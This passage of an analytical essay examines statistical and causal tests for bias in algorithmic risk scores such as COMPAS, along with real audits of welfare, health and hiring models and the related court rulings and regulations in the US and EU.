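Employment raises the same problem even when every record is accurate. Suppose 50% of unemployed defendants and 30% of employed defendants reoffend, whatever their race. Discrimination by local employers has left 40% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants without work. The reoffending rates are then

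black defendants: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%

white defendants: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%.

A score that measures everyone's risk correctly will be 4 points higher on average for black defendants, and the gap will disappear once an auditor adjusts for employment. An auditor who doesn't adjust for employment blames the software for the employers' discrimination, while one who does accepts that discrimination as a good reason to jail more black defendants. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not help the auditor choose between them. This choice matters for COMPAS, whose formula includes employment.

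Adjusting for neighbourhood raises a further difficulty, because neighbourhood can stand in for race where housing is segregated. Police might defend frisking low-risk people in high-crime areas by arguing that it deters others from carrying weapons. To allow for this, Jung and colleagues added police precinct and location type to their New York model. The odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians but stayed at about 2 for black pedestrians. They note that this adjustment can bring back included-variable bias, because a location is only loosely related to how useful a frisk there would be.

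### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes these choices easier to see. The direction of the arrows determines what happens when an auditor holds a variable fixed. Three variables in a row can form a chain, a fork or a collider.

| Structure | Example | Are the two ends associated? | And with the middle held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
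| Chain | race → arrests → score | Yes | No |
| Fork | race ← parents → schooling | Yes | No |
| Collider | race → police stop ← weapon | No | Yes |

In the chain, race affects how often police arrest someone, and arrests raise the score. Adjusting for arrests can hide discrimination because it removes an association that race caused. In the fork, parents pass on both a racial classification and the money that pays for schooling. Adjusting for the parents' circumstances removes an association that the child's own race did not cause.

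A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates an association between them where there was none. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 black pedestrians and 20 of 100 white pedestrians carry a weapon. Police stop all 40 armed people, along with 40 of the 80 unarmed black pedestrians and 20 of the 80 unarmed white ones. Both groups are armed at the same rate, but among the people stopped, 33% of black pedestrians (20 of 60) and 50% of white pedestrians (20 of 40) are armed. The New York weapon rates show the same pattern, which Jung and colleagues treat as weak evidence that officers stopped minorities with less reason for suspicion.

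An auditor can condition on a collider unintentionally by using data collected only on certain people, which has the same effect as holding a variable fixed. Everyone in ProPublica's file had been arrested. If race and conduct both affect arrest, then arrest is a collider, and race and conduct can be related differently in the file than in the population of Broward County.

### Condor's two tests

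Ferrara and colleagues use these structures to interpret Condor causally. They pair its conditional test with an unconditional test of whether the protected attribute A and the ranking S are related.

| | Independent given X | Dependent given X |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | No influence | Causally impossible |
| Dependent overall | Influence through the covariates (A → X → S) | Direct influence (A → S) |

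This reading depends on three assumptions. The first is that the covariates X affect the ranking S, and that S uses no information other than X and the protected attribute A. The second is that S does not affect X. The third is that nothing causes A, which rules out any fork linking A to S. Under these assumptions, A can be associated with S only through a chain that passes through X or a direct arrow from A to S.

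COMPAS does not meet the first assumption, because Northpointe's formula uses answers about work, education and drugs that the Broward file lacks. Race is associated with the score before and after adjustment for the recorded facts, so race would count as a direct influence under the table, even though the software does not take race as an input. For COMPAS, "direct" can mean only that race influences the score through something outside X.

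The assumption about the protected attribute is also doubtful. *Conditional Independence Tests*, a worked example that the statistician Drago Plečko published online, uses the COMPAS data to test whether race is independent of age and of sex, and rejects both hypotheses with p-values below 0.001. Being black does not make a defendant younger or male. The example attributes these associations to possible unmeasured common causes or to selection, meaning how people came to be in the data. Arrest is a plausible source of selection. If police arrest black people at younger ages, black defendants in the data will be younger even if black people in the general population are no younger than others.

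Condor's table has no entry for a characteristic that is correlated with race but not caused by it. If a score (S) is higher for black defendants only because they are younger, the table gives A → X → S, which would mean that race (A) caused their age (X). An auditor might judge a gap due to age quite differently from one that arises because police arrest black people more often for the same conduct.

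Effects that cancel can also defeat the reading. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a simplified model of the Berkeley admissions in which 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. The university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of humanities applicants, regardless of sex. In their model,

gap between men and women = α + λβ,

where α is any direct advantage for men, λ is the difference in the shares applying to science (0.2) and β is the advantage of applying to science (0.7). With α = 0, the gap is 14 points, all of it from the choice of department.

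Suppose the university admits 90% and 20% of female applicants to the two kinds of department, and lowers every man's chance by 14 percentage points. Men's overall rate is 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 6% = 55%, and women's is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. An unconditional test finds no association, while a conditional test finds a 14-point penalty for men in each department. Condor's table lists this combination as impossible. The proof by Ferrara and colleagues relies on taking independence to mean that no path connects A and S, which assumes that effects never cancel. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but in a small sample the unconditional test can miss two effects that only nearly cancel.

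### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim use a more flexible diagram, in which race and age may be associated for unspecified reasons. They divide the covariates X into mediators (W), which race may affect, and confounders (Z), which race may be associated with but does not affect. For COMPAS, the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and charge degree, and the confounders are age and sex.

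Write a₀ for white and a₁ for non-white. S[a₁] is the prediction a person would get if they were non-white, and W[a₀] is the record they would have if they were white. With signs chosen so that the three parts add up to the racial gap, P(S | a₁) − P(S | a₀), they are:

- direct effect = P(S[a₁, W[a₀]] | a₀) − P(S[a₀] | a₀)
- indirect effect = P(S[a₁] | a₀) − P(S[a₁, W[a₀]] | a₀)
- spurious effect = P(S[a₁] | a₁) − P(S[a₁] | a₀)

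The direct effect is how much white defendants' chance of a high-risk prediction would rise if they were non-white but kept the same records. The indirect effect is the further rise if their records also changed to what they would have been had they been non-white. The spurious effect is the rest of the gap between the groups, which comes from differences in age and sex.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) estimated these effects for Northpointe's predictions and for recorded reoffending. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, and the last row is the sum of the three estimates.

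| | Northpointe's prediction | Recorded reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect effect | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious effect | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Total gap | 17.5 | 8.2 |

How the gap splits into effects depends on which covariates the causal diagram treats as mediators and which as confounders. Here the spurious effect is about a fifth of the gap in predictions. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) attributes about 85% of the spurious effect on reoffending to age and the rest to sex.

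The direct effect of 6 points is not enough to support Plečko and Bareinboim's conclusion that the predictions clearly violate the legal ban on treating people differently because of race. Their diagram leaves out the answers about employment, schooling and drug use, so any influence of race that passes through those answers counts as direct.

More usefully, they distinguish the paths a decision may use from those it may not, and call the acceptable ones "business necessity", a legal term. Race should have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden path, while along a permitted path its effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the actual outcome. Forbidding every path gives statistical parity and permitting every path gives sufficiency, so a dispute between those two criteria can be treated as a dispute about which paths to permit.

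Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that permits differences due to age and sex but forbids those along the direct and indirect paths. Northpointe's predictions fail on both forbidden paths but pass on the permitted one, since 3.8 and 3.2 points do not differ significantly. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that they chose these paths arbitrarily.

Matching effects on the prediction to effects on the outcome works less well when the prediction is a yes-or-no label. In the earlier invented example, where a score perfectly separates people with an 80% risk from people with a 20% risk, the two groups differ by 40 points in labels but only 24 points in reoffending. If the predictions in the table are yes-or-no labels, part of their excess over recorded reoffending could come from the cut-off and not from bias.

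### Who decides what counts

Adjusting for a covariate that is linked to race and has no bearing on the outcome is hard to defend. Most disagreement is about covariates that do predict the outcome, such as criminal history and employment.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, two of the researchers who developed risk-adjusted regression, would adjust for any factor to the extent that it predicts the outcome. A judge who follows the best available estimate of risk makes the same decision for any two defendants who are equally likely to reoffend. If the judge ignores a good predictor, some low-risk people will be jailed and some high-risk people released. The obvious objection is that discrimination may have produced the difference in risk, as with the employers above.

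Jung and colleagues' best reply is that misjudging who will reoffend does not repair the labour market, and that accurate estimates can reduce the burden on minorities. In New York, officers frisked even the lowest-risk pedestrians more than 40% of the time. Jung and colleagues point out that the police could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks, especially of minorities, by concentrating on people likely to be armed. This reply is persuasive for weapons but weaker for COMPAS, because unequal policing may distort the outcome being predicted.

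Others would adjust only for differences that someone can justify morally or legally. Plečko and Bareinboim take this view and leave the choice to social consensus and the law. A difference does not seem justified just because it predicts reoffending. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, asks whether a defendant's parent has been to prison. The answer may well predict reoffending, but many people would object to keeping someone in jail because of it.

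This restriction reduces accuracy. When *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) removed the indirect effect of race from a model trained on the COMPAS data, the model's AUC fell by about 12% and the racial disparity by 5%. Removing the spurious effect lowered AUC by about 6% and the disparity by 3%. However, these losses are measured against recorded reoffending, which may reflect the same unequal policing that the restriction is meant to offset. People will still disagree about which paths to permit, but an auditor who includes prior record in a regression has already permitted one, usually without defending the choice.

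Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compare people by how a decision would affect them. They sort defendants into four groups, called principal strata, according to whether each would commit a new crime if released and if detained. Principal fairness requires the decision to be independent of race within each stratum. In their numerical example it holds exactly:

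| Stratum | New crime if released | New crime if detained | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Detained, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 150 | 200 | 20% |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |

The same decisions fail the usual criteria. The judge detains 50% of group 1 and 44% of group 2. Among people who go on to commit a crime, the judge detained 60% of those in group 1 and 50% of those in group 2. The second gap arises because the observed outcome mixes people from different strata. People recorded as committing a new crime include dangerous people whom the judge detained and preventable people whom the judge released, and group 1 has more people in the dangerous stratum.

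Nobody can observe what one person would do both in jail and out of it, so nobody can observe which stratum a person belongs to. Imai and Jiang argue that an auditor can still estimate the detention rate within each stratum under two assumptions. The first is that detention never makes anyone more likely to offend, which means the backlash group is empty. The second is that the file contains all the information the judge used. The second assumption is hard to meet with court records, and the Broward file does not even show clearly whom the court detained.

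Principal fairness also permits rules that use race as an input. In an example from Imai and Jiang, a covariate tends to be higher in one group, and a rule based on the covariate alone would detain 84% of that group and 36% of the other. Lowering that group's scores by a fixed amount brings both rates to 36% and satisfies principal fairness, although a person's race now affects the decision. Imai and Jiang defend their criterion on the grounds that it compares decisions a judge could actually make and does not require imagining a defendant with a different race. However, it does not determine which covariates are legitimate, and they warn that any fairness criterion applied within levels of a covariate can permit discrimination if the covariate is a good proxy for race.

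The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject the assumption that an auditor can vary race while holding its social consequences fixed. They argue that a person's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by the police are part of what it means to belong to a racial group. On this view, a causal diagram with an arrow from race to arrests separates two things that are partly the same, and an auditor who adjusts for arrests removes part of race itself.

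This seems to leave the auditor with the raw gap, which cannot show whether an official is prejudiced or is even-handed in an unequal society. But adjustment could never show this on its own either. Choosing the covariates requires a judgement about which kinds of unequal treatment matter, and whoever chooses them should argue for that judgement before calculating anything.

Imai and Jiang mention that researchers who want to keep the causal approach can study perceived race instead. For example, an experimenter can send employers identical job applications under different names without changing anyone's life history. Such an experiment would reveal little about COMPAS, because changing the race on a defendant's file would not change the score. Jung and colleagues doubt that the effect of race can be rigorously defined, so they compare groups at equal risk without trying to estimate that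 effect.

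## How have auditors and courts used such tests elsewhere?

Since 2016, auditors have used the same kinds of independence tests in health care, welfare and hiring, often with less information about each person than ProPublica had. American courts were already considering this sort of evidence in the 1980s, in disputes over pay and death sentences.

### A health-care score that predicted costs

Health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one such score, which affects millions of patients. They tested sufficiency by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, without conditioning on any other covariates. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would raise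 Black patients' share of those who get the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem was the choice of outcome. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have worse access to care. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $800 on Black patients. A patient with a predicted cost of $4,000 would then have four conditions if white and five if Black. The score passes a sufficiency test if Y is cost but fails if Y is illness.

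Medical records may also be a biased measure of illness, since a doctor has to see a patient before diagnosing anything. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records leave out more illness, and the true gap is wider than the measured one.

In Broward, black defendants were also slightly more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same score. A score that is too low can keep a defendant out of jail but deprive a patient of treatment, so the same statistical result harms opposite groups in the two settings. Arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime, much as health care costs are for illness, but nobody has a better measure of crime to check arrests against.

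### Sweden's parental-benefit model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to decide which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. The benefit pays parents who stay home with a sick child. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an audit of the model. The agency had refused them data for three years, but its supervisory body handed over records of 6,129 investigations from 2017.

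The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse could not have audited error rates without the random cases. Officials learn whether a claim contains a mistake only by checking it, so the flagged cases alone cannot show how many applicants who had made no mistake the model did not flag. Lighthouse used the random sample to estimate how many of the 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how many in each group had made no mistake.

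The table gives ratios between groups. The first column concerns statistical parity, the second separation and the third sufficiency.

| Comparison | Selection rate | False positive rate | Share of flagged people with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
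| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The bottom three rows show a pattern similar to the Broward data. The model wrongly flagged people of foreign background far more often, yet those it flagged were more likely to have made a mistake than flagged people of Swedish background. Lighthouse counts both results as unfairness, but the first disadvantages people of foreign background and the second disadvantages people of Swedish background.

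The finding about women is stronger because both tests show them at a disadvantage. Flagged women were less likely than flagged men to have made a mistake, and in the random sample women made no more mistakes than men. With a sample of 1,047, women's share of all applicants is uncertain by about three points either way. That uncertainty alone would put a selection ratio of 1.5 between roughly 1.3 and 1.7, so chance does not explain the disparity. However, the ratios compare small risks, since the model selected only about one applicant in 200.

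The audit's main weakness is that it adjusts only for the outcome or the flag. Lighthouse received a separate table for each characteristic and could not link them. If women in the scheme earned less than men, the gaps by sex and by income could be partly the same gap. The agency also withheld the model's inputs, so nobody outside the agency can say what produced the disparities.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but answered that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is unconvincing, since an investigation is intrusive even when it ends well. The agency also argued that its models are more accurate than random selection, but a model can be more accurate than random selection and still be unfair to women.

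It had designed its own two-step equal-treatment test. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of selections could fall to 22% before they failed this step. A woman would then be about 2.8 times as likely as a man to face an investigation.

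Only groups that fail the first step go on to the second, which compares a group's share of all flags with its share of correct flags. A group passes if the two shares differ by no more than 10 points. This is a weak version of sufficiency. Suppose half of the flagged people are women, and that 30% of the flagged women and 40% of the flagged men made a mistake. Women's share of the correct flags is then 30/70, or 43%, which is 7 points below their share of all flags, so the model passes. When Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only education failed the first step, and every group passed the second.

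No authority ruled on whether the model discriminated. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025, and its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, so IMY closed the case in November (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI rules (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). The same article describes an internal British assessment from February 2024, in which the Department for Work and Pensions found statistically significant disparities in its own fraud model for every protected characteristic it analysed.

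### Amsterdam's attempt to equalise errors

Amsterdam was much more open. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and it set out to avoid bias from the start. It gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents, and later ran the newsroom's tests on its own records. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was nationality, sex or ethnic background. These are the results for the original version, with base rates calculated from the other figures:

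| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flagged people who needed no investigation | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Base rate | 60% | 47% |

Again, the failure of separation disadvantages one group, and the failure of sufficiency disadvantages the other. The base rates are doubtful because city staff had decided which applications were "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

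The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the measure gives credit for a high base rate, because

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% at these base rates, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

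To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation. On the test data, this nearly closed the gap between the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without finding problem cases at a noticeably better rate. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

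A threshold set too low could account for the extra investigations, but Lighthouse could not explain why the bias had reversed. Lighthouse goes too far in saying that when base rates differ, any reduction in one kind of bias must increase another. The theorems rule out perfect equality on several criteria at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow two gaps together. The pilot does show that a model can pass a fairness test on last year's applicants but fail it on this year's.

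### Shortlisting at a Barcelona job agency

The Barcelona audit comes closest to a test of conditional statistical parity. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined how Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, shortlisted job seekers for employers between September 2017 and September 2022. Staff searched a commercial platform, TalentClue, and chose candidates from the results by hand. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs.

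Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then held one covariate fixed at a time and compared shortlisting rates within each stratum:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
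| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Under 1978 US guidelines for employers, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact. Two of the five ratios are below that threshold. The vacancies that staff matched to women also had lower minimum salaries than those matched to men in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12 of them.

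Omitted-variable bias could explain these ratios, because the file contains nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell accepts that this prevents a full conditional analysis. Fair shortlisting could have produced the ratios if men more often had the experience that better-paid vacancies required. Sex discrimination is also quite possible, since TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did.

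The chi-square tests also treat the 497,000 entries as independent observations, but the same candidate can appear in many pairings, so the p-values are too small. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries, presumably those with no recorded salary.

Galdón-Clavell's central claim, that parity in the totals masked these disparities, is only partly right, because the parity was in hiring and the disparities were in shortlisting. Men's total shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017, when the overall rate was about 18%, and less than 1.3 points higher in 2022. An auditor who compared unadjusted shortlisting rates in 2017 would have found a ratio of women's to men's of roughly 0.7, so examining shortlisting rather than hiring mattered at least as much as conditioning.

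The audit found that people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's active labour force, are missing from the file entirely. Either the service never reached them, or someone had removed them from the data. No conditional test could detect this exclusion, because such tests compare only people within the file.

### Adjusted gaps in the US Supreme Court

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service used regressions to argue that the service paid them less than white colleagues with the same education, job title and length of service. A lower court had rejected the regressions because they left out other influences on pay. The Supreme Court held that missing variables normally affect how persuasive a regression is, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions are too incomplete to consider. The Court also noted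 that the employer had listed other factors without trying to show that including them would remove the gap.

That is a sensible way to treat omitted-variable bias, because anyone can name a variable that a study lacks, and the party that holds the data can usually best find out whether it matters. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and its customers held the questionnaire answers that ProPublica's file lacked.

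A year later, in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court was far less receptive. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for killing a white police officer. McCleskey relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by the law professor David Baldus and colleagues. Defendants received death sentences in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with black victims. The researchers then ran a logistic regression that adjusted for 39 other facts about each case. The protected attribute was the victim's race, and its adjusted odds ratio was 4.3.

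The Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The majority assumed the study was statistically sound but held that McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. In the majority's view, a pattern across thousands of cases decided by different juries could not prove this. It said employment cases were different because one employer makes the decisions and can be called on to explain them.

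The opinion describes defendants as 4.3 times "as likely" to receive a death sentence, which misreads an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Where the chance of a death sentence was already 50%, for example, the true ratio would be only 1.6. The mistake did not affect the outcome, because the majority's objection would have applied to a gap of any ordinary size.

A constitutional challenge to COMPAS based on ProPublica's regression would face the same obstacle. The regression describes how scores differ across thousands of people, and the software does not take race as an input.

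### COMPAS at sentencing

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS concerned due process and did not rest on a statistical test of racial bias. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the score among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the formula's secrecy prevented him from checking its accuracy, the score described groups of people instead of him, and it took his sex into account.

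In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of COMPAS in his sentencing on 13 July 2016, seven weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared. The court reasoned that although Loomis could not inspect the formula, he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the report and argue that other information contradicted the score. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

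The court did bar judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. A concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* said the law permits judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell the two apart if the trial judge lists the score among several reasons.

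Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must also carry warnings about its accuracy:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated them for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
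- Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The third warning drew partly on ProPublica's error rates, which the court quoted. The court noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis and said that it was in no position to judge the research. The warning is of little use to a judge because it gives no figures and does not distinguish unequal error rates from scores that mean different things for different races. A judge who responded by lowering a black defendant's score would, on the Broward data, predict rearrest slightly less accurately. The warning is more useful as a reason to give every defendant's score less weight.

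The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Agencies in New York, California and Florida have also used it, but public information about which ones still do is incomplete. In 2024 Utsav Bahl, Chad Topaz and colleagues reported in the *UCLA Law Review* that using COMPAS in Broward County had reduced confinement for every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups.

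### Selection rates, with and without adjustment

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen people with automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, without conditioning on qualifications or anything else.

European legal scholars have proposed something closer to a conditional independence test. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommend a statistic called conditional demographic disparity as a starting point for discrimination cases in European courts. For each stratum, the auditor takes the disadvantaged group's share of the people rejected and subtracts its share of the people accepted. The results are then averaged, with larger strata counting for more:

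CDD = Σ (people in stratum / all people) × (share of rejected − share of accepted).

The Berkeley admissions figures show how much the choice matters. New York's method would compare overall admission rates of 30% for women and 45% for men in the six largest departments. The ratio is 0.68, well below 0.80. The European statistic, with department as the covariate, comes out like this:

| Department | Women among those rejected | Women among those admitted | Difference in points |
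|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 14.8% | −9.1 |
| B | 3.7% | 4.6% | −0.9 |
| C | 65.6% | 62.7% | +2.9 |
| D | 46.7% | 48.7% | −2.0 |
| E | 68.4% | 63.9% | +4.5 |
| F | 47.5% | 52.2% | −4.7 |
| All six, unadjusted | 46.1% | 31.7% | +14.4 |
| Weighted average (CDD) | | | −1.9 |

One method finds a serious disparity against women, and the other finds a slight one in their favour. In the weighted average, department A's result also offsets those of departments C and E, so a court should look at each department's figures as well as the average.

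An unadjusted rule is simple and prevents employers from explaining away a gap with a convenient covariate. But it also counts justified differences against employers, and it can pass a tool whose biases cancel out. The conditional statistic avoids those errors only if the court picks the right covariates, and a bad choice introduces included-variable bias.

New York's rule has had little visible effect so far. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues (2024), which found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit and that 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. Because those employers had chosen to publish, the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

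### Federal enforcement in the United States

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Statistical audits matter more here than in any other part of American discrimination law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon the doctrine as far as possible, and several agencies did so during 2026.

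The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department dropped a decades-old standard, so a school policy that harms one group of students more than others now counts as discrimination only if the school intended to discriminate (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact rules in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

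By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, and the White House was reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the 0.80 benchmark. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had also rolled back protections against lending discrimination. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a second lawsuit to overturn that change, brought by a civil rights group.

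The Federal Trade Commission's two reasons, as summarised in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, were that bringing cases without evidence of intent exceeds its authority and effectively forces companies to make decisions based on race. The second argument has some merit against a rule that compares raw selection rates, since the easiest way to comply is to aim for equal rates. It is weaker against a conditional test, because a company whose applicants differ in relevant qualifications can pass with unequal selection rates and without looking at anyone's race.

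Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal statutes, so workers can still sue their employers over it. State and city rules such as New York's also remain in force. But private plaintiffs rarely have the data that a regulator can demand, and an audit can establish little without data on the people rejected.

### Bias duties and sensitive data in the EU

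The EU has moved in the other direction, though slowly. Its AI Act classes systems used in employment and in access to public benefits as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion or a list of covariates, so a provider could reach different verdicts on the same system depending on whether it tests for separation, sufficiency or conditional statistical parity.

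These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. *AI Act*, a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, and it covers quality management.

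Every test in this field requires the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, but European data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health and some other characteristics. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. The amendment also extends this permission to the organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Its preamble gives the example of risk scores for people applying for public permits or licences.

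Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits a provider to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict necessity and strong safeguards in January 2026. A conditional independence test should usually meet the second condition easily, because a synthetic ethnic label cannot show how a system treated a real person.

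None of this gives outsiders a right to the data. Barcelona's file did not record sex for 24% of entries, and Sweden's agency refused to release recent figures, even in aggregate. Amsterdam's arrangement is the most promising of the three. The city kept the personal records, ran the tests Lighthouse designed, and returned only counts for each group. But Lighthouse had to trust those counts, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.
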